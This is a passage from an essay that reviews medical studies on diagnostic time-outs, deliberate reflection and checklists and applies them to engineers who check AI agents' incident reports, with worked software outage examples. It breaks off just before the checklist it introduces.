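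In *A pause in pediatrics* (Yale, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), eight clinicians used diagnostic time-outs with hospitalized children over 12 months. More than half of the time-outs did not confirm the initial diagnosis, every one led to some new action, and only one took a burdensome amount of time.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how many of the errors found in about half the time-outs would have been missed without the procedure. The clinicians picked the cases themselves, mostly by intuition. Something already seemed off about these patients, so the clinicians might have reconsidered many of the diagnoses the next day anyway. Suppose they held 20 time-outs and 12 of the initial diagnoses were wrong. The time-outs helped two patients if the clinicians would have corrected ten of those diagnoses anyway, and 12 if they would have corrected none, but the study would report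 the same figure in both cases.

A diagnosis that doctors fail to confirm may still be correct. In the heart disease experiment by Eva and colleagues, less experienced physicians often abandoned a correct diagnosis, and a time-out could encourage that. The number of new actions is also a poor measure of a time-out's benefit, because it includes unnecessary tests. To measure the benefit, a hospital would have to take the cases its doctors doubt, randomly assign half of them to a time-out, and compare how many diagnoses in each half turn out wrong.

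The Brigham project did measure diagnostic errors, though without random assignment. According to *Improving the Safety of Diagnosis and Therapy in the Inpatient Setting*, a summary from AHRQ, the US agency that funded the project, the hospital introduced the card along with online training and a questionnaire for patients. It also developed a risk score in the electronic health record, which flagged patients green, yellow or red and suggested a time-out for those at higher risk. The researchers sampled 675 of 9,147 hospital stays, about half from before the launch and half from after. They estimated that the share of patients with a diagnostic error fell from 20.9% to 16.5%.

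That drop could easily be due to chance. The odds ratio was 0.75, with a margin of error from 0.43 to 1.29, so the data are compatible with a large improvement or a modest deterioration. The error rate fell by about 21%; the 25% reduction in relative risk that AHRQ reports is the fall in the odds. An earlier conference abstract, *An EHR-integrated intervention to prevent diagnostic errors in acute care*, gives the same two rates but an adjusted odds ratio of 0.84, which is a smaller reduction. Even with simple random samples, the researchers would have needed about 1,200 patients in each period to detect a drop of this size reliably.

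There are other reasons for caution. The first period ended in March 2020 and the second began in January 2021, so the pandemic changed both the patients and the hospital in between. The roughly 20 doctors who judged whether an error had occurred had also taken part in the intervention. Even if errors did fall, nobody could tell whether the drop came from the time-out, the risk flags, the questionnaire or the training.

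Doctors may also skip the pause. *Implementation of a bundle to improve diagnosis in hospitalized patients* (2024) describes a pilot at the University of Michigan with 37 physicians and 160 patients. The researchers offered an optional checklist to prompt a diagnostic pause, along with other optional aids: privacy screens, noise-cancelling headphones, breathing exercises and an app that suggests diagnoses. Physicians used the checklist on 17 of 44 shifts, and one dismissed its contents as "third year medical school stuff".

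After the launch, the physicians' patients had an average of 6.1 laboratory tests, up from 4.7. But the physicians' confidence hardly changed, and they listed 2.0 possible diagnoses per patient compared with 1.8 before, a difference that could be due to chance. If the intervention did cause the extra tests, the physicians may have used them mostly to check explanations they already had. The pilot didn't measure diagnostic errors.

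There is no good evidence yet on whether time-outs reduce errors. Ely's randomized trial was registered as a study of a time-out, but it tested a list of diagnoses.

### The problem of when to pause

Many templates recommend letting people call a time-out when something feels wrong, which takes little effort. The Child Health Patient Safety Organization's *Team Diagnostic Timeout Template*, for example, lists a gut feeling among its triggers. But someone who has settled on a diagnosis too early usually feels fine about it. Garber and colleagues warn that patients with several risk factors could "slip through the cracks" when an overconfident clinician sees no uncertainty.

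How much this matters depends on how well people's doubts track their errors. In the eye-tracking experiment, the residents were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Suppose the same is true of an overseer who reads 1,000 agent reports, of which 100 are wrong. If the overseer pauses over the 200 that feel least certain, about 20 of those will be wrong, the same as if they had picked 200 at random. In practice, doubt probably predicts errors better than that, especially for an experienced engineer like Palcuie. But a confident report also reduces doubt, which makes the overseer less likely to pause when the report is wrong.

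Letting someone else call the time-out can help. Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication*, let nurses on a 48-bed children's unit call them. The nurses called 13 time-outs in six months. Six led to further tests or examinations, and two led to more intensive care. Before the trial, 28% of 90 surveyed nurses (about 25) had said that a time-out would have helped at least one patient in the previous eight weeks. The nurses may therefore have called fewer time-outs than they saw a need for, although several could have had the same patient in mind.

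A computer can also pick the cases, but the Brigham group's risk score wasn't very good at it. In *Performance of an Ehr-Embedded Prediction Algorithm for Identifying Diagnostic Errors*, Goyal, Dalal and colleagues checked 175 patients and found harmful errors in 16. The published accuracy figures imply that the score classified about 90 patients as high-risk, including ten of the 16. Picking 90 patients at random would have included about eight of the 16.

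The score did better when the researchers adjusted it for how uncertain the written diagnosis was, catching about 12 of the 16 while flagging around 70 patients. However, they used the discharge diagnosis as well as the admission diagnosis, and a doctor deciding whether to pause during a hospital stay doesn't have the discharge diagnosis yet. For agent reports, this kind of adjustment would also depend on the agent expressing uncertainty when it should.

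Teams that pause on every case don't have to choose which cases need a pause. *A diagnostic time-out to improve differential diagnosis in pediatric abdominal pain* (Kasick, Melvin and Perera, 2021) describes a hospital that asked its teams to pause for every child admitted with abdominal pain. The written lists of possible diagnoses improved only marginally.

It's harder to make people think about a prompt than to make them respond to it. *Impact of a “Chart Closure” Hard Stop Alert on Prescribing* describes a blood pressure treatment program in which doctors responded to 6 of 105 alerts when responding was optional, and to 122 of 179 when they had to respond before closing the patient's chart. But clicking a reason for dismissing the alert counted as a response. An overseer who must complete a time-out for every agent report, when nearly all the reports are correct, will probably learn to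 click through it quickly.

### Which agent reports deserve a time-out

An overseer needs triggers for a time-out that work even when the agent's report is convincing, so the team should set them in advance and base them on facts about the incident rather than on how anyone feels about the diagnosis.

High stakes are the most obvious reason to call a time-out. In the cache outage, with 40 hours at stake and a 10% chance of error, a three-minute time-out is worthwhile under the stopping rule if it exposes more than one in 80 wrong reports, not counting the time for any checks it leads to. With only two hours at stake, as with the feature flag, it has to expose more than one in four. It therefore makes sense to require time-outs for serious incidents and skip them for most small ones. The team should take the severity from its own monitoring, because the agent can get that wrong too, as Claude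 did in the release case.

The moment before an irreversible step is a clear time to stop, like the moment before the incision in surgery. The overseer goes through the card before anyone deletes data or wipes a faulty server along with its logs. This trigger protects evidence that nobody can recover later. But it would miss the cache outage, because the team can remove the extra servers at any time. The harm there comes when everyone stops looking. People rarely reopen the ticket on a serious incident, so it would be reasonable to treat closing it as an irreversible step too.

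Huang and colleagues used repeat failure as the trigger when they picked patients who had come back within two weeks. This trigger fits the cache outage best. When the same errors return after a repair, the first diagnosis is more likely to have been wrong or incomplete, however confident the second report sounds. Claude had blamed demand for outage after outage, and a rule requiring a time-out at the second one would have led a newcomer without Palcuie's experience to question that diagnosis. However, the rule does not catch the first wrong report, and somebody has to notice that two incidents are the same, which is harder if their tickets have different titles.

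Random selection catches few errors. If 100 of a team's 1,000 reports are wrong, examining 50 at random will turn up only about five of them. But the sample will include reports that the other triggers leave out, where everyone felt sure and the incident seemed minor and never came back. If the engineers establish the true cause in all 50 cases and find five wrong reports, the agent's overall error rate is probably between 3% and 22%. This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on anyone's confidence, and it narrows as the sample grows. The team can also use the sample to check whether its other triggers are missing many errors.

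## Requiring people to consider alternative explanations

Forced alternatives requires people to name other explanations and test each one against the evidence before they settle on any. This is stricter than the discussion on the Brigham time-out card.

The version with the most research behind it is deliberate reflection, which two researchers in Rotterdam developed for doctors. Mamede and Schmidt, in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, illustrate it with a 48-year-old former smoker who has had three sudden attacks of breathlessness during exertion. The doctor first writes down a diagnosis, such as asthma, and then makes three lists:

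- findings that support asthma, such as wheezing and attacks that pass without treatment
- findings that speak against it, such as his age and the lack of any allergies
- findings that asthma should have produced but that don't appear in the case, such as a longer out-breath

The doctor then asks what else it could be if asthma is wrong, and makes the same three lists for each alternative. In the example, the alternatives are chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and a blood clot in the lung. Finally, the doctor ranks the diagnoses and picks one.

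The third list is probably the most useful for an overseer. An agent report describes what the agent found, so a reader can easily see what fits its conclusion but has to know the system to notice what is missing.

Deliberate reflection ends with a ranking of explanations because the experiments use written cases that already contain all the necessary information. An engineer can usually get more information, so a version for software also needs a step for choosing a test that distinguishes between the explanations.

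### A worked outage

Suppose an online shop's checkout normally takes one second, and at 14:05 it starts taking 12. An agent investigates and blames a release that went live at 13:50, which added a fraud check to every order. It recommends going back to the previous version.

The overseer names two alternative explanations. The company that processes card payments may be responding slowly, or a daily backup that began at 14:00 may be locking the orders table, so new orders have to wait.

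| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against | Where an order would spend its time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fraud check | The release came shortly before the slowdown | Checkout was normal for the first 15 minutes, and the servers' processors are nearly idle | In the fraud check |
| Slow payment company | It had a similar slowdown last month | Its status page shows no problems | Waiting for the payment company |
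| Backup locking the orders table | It began five minutes before the slowdown | It runs every day without trouble | Waiting for the orders table |

The overseer leaves out the fact that only checkout is slow, because it fits all three explanations equally well. The table also shows what the agent's explanation doesn't account for. A slow fraud check on the shop's own servers should have kept their processors busy and slowed orders from 13:50 onward.

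Engineers could try to test the agent's diagnosis by undoing the release, but that takes 20 minutes, and the backup usually finishes at 14:45. If they start at 14:25, checkout may recover at 14:45 whether the release or the backup caused the problem. They would then have misleading evidence for the diagnosis, like the doctors whose patient felt better on steroids.

A trace is a better test because it records how long a single order spends at each step, and the explanations predict different times. If the overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is wrong, a trace has a 90% chance of exposing the error, and a mistaken rollback would waste two hours, the trace takes five minutes and saves about 32 on average.

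Suppose the trace shows that the order spent 11 of its 12 seconds waiting for the orders table. This points to the backup, which the overseer can stop to restore service. But the ticket should stay open, because the same backup caused no trouble yesterday. Although the trace rules out a slow fraud check, the release may have changed something else, such as how long each order needs the table.

### Which doctors and which cases benefited

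Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, gave 16 cases to 42 residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) in Brazil. The residents diagnosed some cases by first impression and others by reflection. Reflection made no significant difference overall. It improved accuracy on complex cases but not on simple ones.

*Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features* (Mamede, Splinter and colleagues, 2012) later examined which errors the procedure prevents. It used an experiment in which 34 residents and 50 fourth-year students each diagnosed four cases quickly and four by reflection. The analysis focused on distracting features, which strongly suggest a disease that the patient doesn't have. For example, a doctor may blame a patient's weak muscles on a statin, a drug that can damage muscle, when the real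 cause is an overactive thyroid.

| Residents' diagnoses | Quick | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43% | 52% |
| Plausible but incorrect | 18% | 21% |
| Wrong because of a distracting feature | 21% | 12% |
| Wrong for another reason | 18% | 15% |

With reflection, the residents gave 13 more correct diagnoses out of 136 and made 13 fewer errors linked to distracting clues. The other categories hardly changed. This suggests that reflection helps people who have fixed on a striking but irrelevant clue, although the researchers identified those clues only after the experiment.

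Mamede and Schmidt report that students gained nothing overall from reflection, doing better with it on simple cases and worse on complex ones. Reflection seems to help when a case is hard enough to get wrong but not so hard that people can't recognize the answer.

Reflection can also help people after a recent experience has misled them. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (2014), 38 residents read a Wikipedia article about a disease and diagnosed a set of cases six hours later. They correctly diagnosed 56% of the cases that resembled the disease in the article, compared with 70% of those that resembled a disease they hadn't read about. After deliberately reflecting on the cases that resembled the disease in the article, they got 71% right.

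In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), residents were misled by similar-looking cases they had just evaluated. Reflection raised second-year residents' scores from 1.55 to 2.03 out of 4, and first-year residents' from 2.03 to 2.31. Both groups still missed over 40% of the available points. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes another experiment, on dengue fever, which found that reflection doesn't always correct this kind of error.

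An agent report could have a similar effect to the Wikipedia article, since it also puts one explanation in the reader's mind first. But the report's influence may be harder to undo, because it makes a direct claim about the incident, while the article didn't mention the residents' patients.

*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) has the clearest data on confidence. The researchers showed 12 pictures of skin conditions to 61 final-year medical students in Brazil, who had 30 seconds to give a first diagnosis. One group then spent three and a half minutes weighing that diagnosis against two alternatives, while the other looked for medical terms in a word puzzle. Afterwards, the reflection group got 49.7% right and the puzzle group 38.4%.

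That gap overstates the benefit because the reflection group started ahead, 46.0% to 40.5%. The reflection group gained 3.8 percentage points, less than half a picture per student, while the puzzle group lost 2.1. The researchers also assigned whole groups of students by hospital rotation instead of randomizing individuals, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Reflection had no clear effect on the students' confidence. On the six hardest pictures, the reflection group got 23% right but reported 59% confidence. An overseer who has worked through the alternatives may therefore still be badly overconfident, and shouldn't trust the answer just because they did the exercise.

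### Whether the alternatives do the work

The gains in these experiments could have come from looking at the case again, because in all of them the people who reflected also got a second look and more time to think. In the 2012 analysis, participants had eight minutes per case under both conditions, but when they diagnosed quickly they also had to do a word puzzle in that time. In the Wikipedia experiment, the residents reflected on cases they had already diagnosed, and nobody took a second look without following the reflection procedure.

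*Think Twice* (Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, 2020) compared different ways of reflecting on an initial diagnosis. Doctors became more accurate on difficult cases whatever kind of evidence they looked for. Mamede and Schmidt accept that just having people go through a case again may work as well as the full procedure and would take less time.

However, simply inviting people to look again achieves very little. *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis* (Mamede and Schmidt, 2017) describes an experiment in which doctors could revise any of their diagnoses. Only about 60% of the initial diagnoses were accurate, but the doctors revised just 8%, and the average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2. The review found larger gains when doctors were told to go back to specific evidence in the case than when they were only told to be careful.

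### Two trials that found no benefit

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a much lighter procedure in a randomized online trial. Its name, SLOW, stands for four questions: are you sure, what is lacking or how do the facts link together, could the opposite be true, and what would the worst case be? Medical students and doctors worked through ten cases designed to trigger particular biases. After each case, the SLOW group had to complete a checklist based on these questions before going on.

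The SLOW group got an average of 2.8 cases right and the control group 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The SLOW group took 1,472 seconds in total and the control group 1,359. That difference is only about 11 seconds per case and could also be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people clicked through the prompts. The researchers did not measure confidence.

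The researchers wanted 168 participants, but about three quarters of the 300 they recruited gave incomplete or unusable answers. The paper reports 76 in the analysis, though its table shows 74, with 37 in each group. The researchers had hoped for a 10% improvement, or about one more correct case in ten, and the margin of error runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more. Even with the small sample, an improvement as large as they hoped for is therefore unlikely, unless the dropouts made the two groups no longer comparable.

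The cases may have been too hard for any prompt to help. Only one participant solved the case about base rates (how common a condition is to begin with), and some other cases tested statistical reasoning more than diagnosis.

In separate interviews, the researchers asked 20 students and doctors to think aloud as they worked through the cases, and gave SLOW to 15 of them. The interviewees found the tool helpful, and the researchers thought it led to safer treatment plans. A team that judges such a tool by asking its engineers whether it helps could easily adopt one that doesn't make them more accurate.

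SLOW has only one prompt about alternatives and doesn't require any lists of evidence, so we can infer little about the full procedure from its failure. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) came much closer to testing the full procedure in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*. They randomly assigned 186 fourth- and fifth-year students in Dublin to diagnose four written cases by first impression, by reflection with two alternatives, or by reflection with six.

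| Group | First impression correct | Correct diagnosis among those listed | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | – | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 70% | 42% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 72% | 41% |

The differences in final accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Confidence changed by only about 0.1 points in both reflection groups, on a scale where first ratings averaged around three. The students had an hour for the four cases and were advised to spend no more than 15 minutes on each, but the researchers didn't record how long anyone took.

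Students who listed alternatives wrote down the correct diagnosis about 70% of the time but chose it only about 42% of the time. More guesses will naturally include more right answers, but in nearly half of the cases students got wrong, they had written down the correct diagnosis. They needed a way to choose between the explanations more than they needed a longer list.

### What could explain the conflicting results

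One difference is that Mamede's group compared reflection with diagnoses that doctors had made in a hurry, while Lambe's control group had no reason to rush. Lambe and colleagues suspect that many of the control group's "first impressions" were already fairly well thought through. If so, requiring overseers to consider alternative explanations may help those who would otherwise skim the report, but add less for those who would have read it carefully anyway.

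People also need enough knowledge to tell the alternatives apart. Lambe's students often thought of the right disease but may not have known which findings set it apart from the others. Mamede and colleagues say the students in the 2012 analysis had the same difficulty, and Mamede's group has since tried teaching doctors those distinguishing features directly. A new engineer could similarly list a broken cache as a possible cause without knowing that the number of prompts users sent would distinguish it from a surge in demand.

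Students can benefit from the procedure, since those in the skin experiment improved somewhat. Whether it helps probably depends more on how hard the case is for that person than on their job title. It is therefore hard to decide in advance who should use the procedure, because an overseer may not know how hard an incident is until someone has solved it.

Another difference is whether people can gather new evidence. In *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis* (Sibbald, de Bruin and Cavalcanti, 2013), residents examined a simulator that imitates a heart patient and then used a checklist to review their diagnosis. According to Mamede and Schmidt, the review helped only when the residents could examine the simulator again.

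Lambe's students had to choose using only what was on the page, and an overseer who fills in a table of alternatives from the agent's report alone has the same limitation. In the shop outage, the report didn't mention the idle processors or the backup, so the overseer had to open the monitoring tools to find them. Being able to check the system is the best reason to think that requiring people to consider alternatives could work better in software than in the written experiments, where nobody could run a test to settle the question. This is still a prediction, because none of these experiments involved engineers.

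Finally, the alternatives have to be serious. Students whom Lambe and colleagues asked for six alternatives gave an average of three, while those asked for two gave 1.9. The experiment therefore compared about two alternatives with about three, and provides little evidence about longer lists. It does suggest that people given a form with six blanks will leave many of them empty or write filler.

A useful alternative should explain the main symptom and predict at least one result that the leading explanation doesn't. In the shop outage, "a hardware fault somewhere" would be filler because it doesn't predict anything in particular about the trace. Two useful alternatives are probably enough for most incidents, whether the overseer or an AI system comes up with them.

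Whether people think of alternatives before or after weighing the evidence may also matter. In an experiment with nearly 400 students and doctors, Ilgen and colleagues found no benefit from asking for the three most likely diagnoses first and then for the evidence on each. Mamede and Schmidt objected that alternatives should arise from evidence that contradicts the first diagnosis, which leaves room for unexpected ideas. Their objection may be right, but it can't explain Lambe's result, because those students did start with a single diagnosis and look for evidence against it.

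Teaching the procedure once may not be enough. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, family doctors in training studied examples of deliberate reflection and explained it on video. One to three weeks later, they were no more accurate on new cases than doctors who had only practiced diagnosing, and they spent no more time on them. A team that wants engineers to consider alternative explanations should therefore add that step to the incident form.

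### Talking oneself out of a correct answer

Considering alternatives can also lead people to abandon a correct explanation. In Lambe's experiment, students in the reflection groups corrected a wrong first diagnosis in 30 cases and abandoned a right one in 40. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that changing their minds helped.

This risk grows as agents become more accurate. Lambe's reflection groups began with about 47% of their diagnoses right. By that figure, they corrected roughly 14% of their wrong diagnoses and abandoned roughly 21% of their right ones. If 900 of 1,000 agent reports were right, overseers with the same rates would correct 14 wrong reports and reject about 190 right ones, so they would be right far more often if they accepted every report.

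Experienced engineers would presumably reject far fewer correct reports than that. The Brazilian residents, for instance, did no worse on simple cases when they reflected. But if nine in ten reports are right, overseers must correct wrong reports at more than nine times the rate at which they reject right ones for the requirement to reduce errors overall.

The procedure also takes time. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) describes an editorial on the 2010 experiment in which two doctors at Tufts Medical Center pointed out that the researchers hadn't considered the extra time, and argued that doctors must use reflection selectively. As with time-outs, this mostly means saving the procedure for serious incidents. If it takes eight minutes and 10% of reports are wrong, it would have to expose more than two-thirds of the wrong reports to be worthwhile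 for a problem as small as the feature flag.

An overseer can reduce the risk of rejecting a correct report by using the list of alternative explanations only to choose a test, and by keeping the agent's diagnosis as the leading explanation until a result counts against it. Even then, one result may not be enough. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are wrong, and a test flags 60% of the wrong reports and 5% of the correct ones. It will flag 60 wrong reports and 45 correct ones, so a flagged report has only about a 57% chance of being wrong. The overseer should therefore run a second, different test before rejecting it.

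## Diagnostic checklists

A checklist supplies the questions, or some of the possible answers, before anything goes wrong, whereas Lambe's students had to come up with the alternatives themselves.

AHRQ distinguishes two types of diagnostic checklist. A process checklist contains questions about one's own reasoning, such as "what else could this be?" A content checklist lists specific causes to consider, or features to look at, in a given kind of case. Both differ from the checklists surgeons and pilots use, which make sure people carry out steps they already know.

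Suppose a team releases a new version of its login service, and soon afterwards one user in 20 can't log in. The three types might look like this:

| Type | When the team uses it | Example items |
|---|---|---|
| Known steps | Before the release | Did the automated tests pass on this exact version? Has someone applied the database change? Can we restore the old version? |
| Process checklist | During the diagnosis | What else could this be? Did I settle on the first idea I had? What is the worst it could be? |
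| Content checklist | During the diagnosis | Expired certificate; setting missing on some servers; database change not applied; old and new versions running together; outage at an outside company |

An engineer who forgets the database change had the right plan but made a mistake carrying it out. AHRQ calls this an error of execution, and a list of steps easily prevents it. An engineer who blames the release when an outside company is down has made an error of planning. Asking "what else could this be?" makes that engineer repeat the same reasoning, with no hint of what is missing. A content checklist gives a hint, though AHRQ suspects that even current ones may not be specific enough. The success of checklists in surgery is therefore weak evidence that they will improve diagnosis.

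### Ely's trial with real patients

Ely's randomized trial tested content checklists on 100 patients at the University of Iowa between 2010 and 2013. Seven of the 14 physicians worked as usual. The other seven took the history, examined the patient and stated their diagnosis and any alternatives. They then read aloud a checklist card for the patient's main symptom, usually with the patient listening, and could revise their diagnosis. Each card listed an average of 22 diagnoses, starting with the most common, and marked the ones that doctors often miss or that are dangerous to miss.

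A month later, the researchers used medical records and phone calls to find out what had actually been wrong with the patients. They counted the original diagnosis as an error if the correct one would probably have changed the patient's care. They found 17 errors.

| Setting | Physicians (checklist / usual care) | Patients (checklist / usual care) | Average error rate with checklist | Average error rate with usual care |
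|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day clinic | 4 / 5 | 26 / 32 | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| Emergency department | 3 / 2 | 27 / 15 | 19.1% | 45.0% |
| Both | 7 / 7 | 53 / 47 | 11.2% | 17.8% |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = .46). Based on the published averages, the margin of error runs from about 25 percentage points fewer errors to 12 points more. The trial was so small that this range includes a reduction larger than the whole error rate under usual care.

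Ely planned the trial as a pilot and calculated that a trial would need 230 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 20% to 10%. With about 50 patients in each group, the chance was only about one in four, so a checklist that prevented half of all errors would probably have shown no statistically significant benefit.

The result in the emergency department was statistically significant (p = .04), but it compares three physicians with two, and the researchers had not planned that comparison. A stronger reason for doubt is that only one of the 53 readings of the card turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one, based on the diagnoses the researchers recorded before and after each reading. In that case, the physician had blamed a patient's swollen legs on kidney failure, and the card prompted the physician to suspect two of the patient's medicines. The swelling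 went away when the patient stopped taking them.

The gap in the emergency department is about seven errors among 27 patients, and reading the cards can explain at most one of them. The rest must come from chance, differences between the physicians, or physicians thinking harder because they knew they would have to read a card. There is slight evidence for the last explanation, since the checklist physicians named 4.3 possible diagnoses before reading the card, while the others named 3.4.

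After reading the checklist card, participants named an average of 6.5 diagnoses. None of them abandoned a correct diagnosis, and only one ordered an extra test. Reading a card took 80 seconds on average, so it took about 71 minutes of reading to correct one diagnosis. That would be worthwhile for an overseer when a wrong report wastes 40 hours. But the trial produced only one correction, so the true rate could be anywhere from one in ten readings to one in 2,000.

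*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) has since tested the same idea on a much larger scale, with software instead of cards. It followed 1,204 patients at four Swiss emergency departments, which alternated between periods with and without a program that suggested diagnoses after the doctor had examined the patient. In both groups, 18% of patients had signs of a poor diagnosis over the next two weeks, such as a changed diagnosis or an unplanned return for care.

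A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least in departments like these, where a senior doctor also discussed every case. Hautz and colleagues point out that such programs have done better in vignette studies, which provide all the relevant information. In a hospital, many errors happen because nobody collected the crucial information, and a list of diseases may do little about that. An agent report that leaves out a whole category of errors also lacks crucial information.

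### Two checklists on the same heart tracings

*Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019) compared a process checklist with a content checklist. The researchers asked 40 first-year residents and 21 more experienced cardiology trainees to interpret 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), each accompanied by a short description of the patient.

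The researchers had designed half the cases to mislead. Five of the tracings showed more than one important problem, to encourage satisfaction of search. Another five came with a plausible but wrong suggestion. In one, a nurse was worried about atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that the patient didn't have.

The doctors wrote down an interpretation, moved to a new screen to check it, and could then revise it. The researchers had randomly assigned them to one of three ways of checking:

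- The control group simply had to check carefully.
- The debiasing group had a process checklist, which included whether they had been comprehensive, whether any of five named biases had affected them, and what the worst case would be.
- The content group had a list of six features to look at, including heart rate, rhythm and signs of poor blood supply to the heart.

Neither checklist significantly reduced errors, which averaged 1.19 per tracing. Doctors averaged 0.67 errors on ordinary tracings, 1.08 on those with a wrong suggestion and 1.82 on those with several problems, though the last group also had more to miss. The debiasing checklist didn't help with the misleading cases either, even though the test favored it: the doctors had just learned about the relevant biases and practiced on six examples.

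The second look changed very little in any group. Doctors revised only 97 of 1,220 interpretations (8%), and the average number of errors in those 97 was almost unchanged (1.87 before revision and 1.86 after).

The five cases with a wrong suggestion are the most relevant to overseers, who also start from someone else's conclusion. In these cases, first-year residents made 1.84 errors in the control group, 1.75 with the debiasing checklist and 1.34 with the content checklist. The result for the content checklist is encouraging but tentative, because it is one comparison among many and the experienced trainees did slightly worse with the content checklist (0.60 errors) than without one (0.40).

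Earlier experiments with the same content checklist had better results. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (2013), 15 experts tried several ways of reading and checking ECGs, and AHRQ lists the checklist as effective in that study. *Finding and fixing mistakes* (2014) found that clinicians at every level could use it to correct their errors, and that novices benefited most. Sibbald and colleagues note that the 2013 cases were more complex and produced almost three times as many errors per case, so there was more to correct. Their own study had only about 20 doctors per group, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

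A recent trial also found no clear benefit from a checklist. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026) gave 31 Spanish pediatricians ten children's ECGs, along with a ten-item content checklist for a randomly chosen group. Pediatricians with the checklist identified 72.5% of the tracings that indicated a risk of sudden death, compared with 79.2% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a checklist may not be enough for people who lack the expertise to interpret what it points to. They also warn that people may overlook whatever isn't on the list.

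### When the right answer isn't on the list

The clearest evidence about what happens then comes from *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021). In the study, 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin each saw six simulated patients who were short of breath, and could request any of 30 tests before making each diagnosis.

The researchers randomly divided the students into groups. The control group just gave a diagnosis. A second group also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students did the same but had a list of 17 possible causes of breathlessness. For each of these students, the list contained the correct diagnosis for three patients and omitted it for the other three. The researchers told them the list might be incomplete.

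| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Tests requested | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 59 | 24.1 | 2 min 59 s |
| Own alternatives, no list | 53% | 65 | 22.0 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the correct diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 23.1 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without the correct diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 23.4 | 4 min 20 s |

A list helped a great deal when it contained the answer. When it didn't, it may have done slight harm, though the drop from 49% to 43% could be due to chance. Having to write down alternatives without a list made no clear difference, which fits the disappointing results from Lambe's experiment and the SLOW prompts.

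The effect on confidence is more worrying for overseers. After statistical adjustment, students were about ten points more confident with a list, whether or not it contained the answer. When it didn't, they were no more likely to be right than without a list. Students with a list also spent longer on each case but didn't request more tests.

An engineering team would normally write its content checklist from past incidents, so the list will cover failures it has seen before. By the Berlin figures, a list improves accuracy overall if it contains the true cause in more than about one incident in five. Many teams could reach that rate for everyday failures, but their lists would prepare overseers for familiar problems and perhaps make them overconfident about new ones.

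Agents make this harder, because an agent can work through the same list before anyone reads its report. Suppose the list contains the cause of 80 out of 100 incidents, and the agent correctly diagnoses 72 of those and ten of the other 20. The overseer needs help with the 18 incidents the agent got wrong, and the list contains the cause of only eight of them, or 44%. At the Berlin rates, the list would improve the overseer's accuracy on those 18 by about eight percentage points, compared with about 20 if it covered 80% of them. The students' figures won't carry over exactly to engineers, but the better an agent gets at checking listed causes, the less an overseer gains from checking them again.

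Telling overseers that the list is incomplete probably won't solve this, since the Berlin students had that warning too. It might help more to have them write down any symptom that none of the listed causes explains, but nobody has tested this.

### The wider pattern

*Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, a 2022 systematic review by Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, found 25 diagnostic checklists. Only 14 studies had measured whether one of them reduced errors or improved outcomes. Seven found an improvement, six found none, and one had mixed results.

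Checklists showed a benefit less often in the stronger study designs. Two of the six randomized trials found a benefit, compared with four of the five studies that measured people's performance before and after using a checklist. People in a before-and-after study may improve simply because they get a second look.

The reviewers also sorted the checklists by content. Five of the seven studies of checklists with concrete tasks, such as measuring an interval on an ECG, found that people made fewer errors. Four of the ten studies of checklists aimed at thinking, which included lists of possible diagnoses and questions about bias, found the same. This suggests that people do better when told to look at something than when told to think about something. But with so few studies, a difference this size could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers counted some checklists in both groups. Four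 of the five successes with concrete tasks came from Sibbald's research, mostly with the same ECG checklist.

The fifth success is relevant to failures with two causes. Medical students read chest X-rays with and without a checklist. On the X-rays that showed several abnormalities, they found 50.1% of the abnormalities with the checklist and 41.9% without it.

Process checklists still have supporters. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a January 2026 review, describes them as a way to prevent premature closure and gives TWED as an example. TWED prompts doctors to consider threats to the patient, what else could be wrong, the evidence, and dispositional factors such as their own tiredness. According to Al-Khafaji and colleagues, in one study with five cases, participants who used TWED scored 18.5 out of 50, while those who didn't scored 12.5. A similar study with ten cases found no improvement.

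### A checklist for agent reports

No one seems to have tested a checklist on engineers who review agent reports. The closest experiment is in *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024). Fourteen radiographers assessed five sets of bone and joint X-rays with the help of an AI system, then did so again with a six-part checklist. Eleven got the same score as before, and three did worse, which is another example of people abandoning correct answers after checking them. The AI system was right about every case, so the experiment couldn't show whether the checklist would help people catch an AI system's mistakes.

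With that caution, a short checklist for overseers could look like this:

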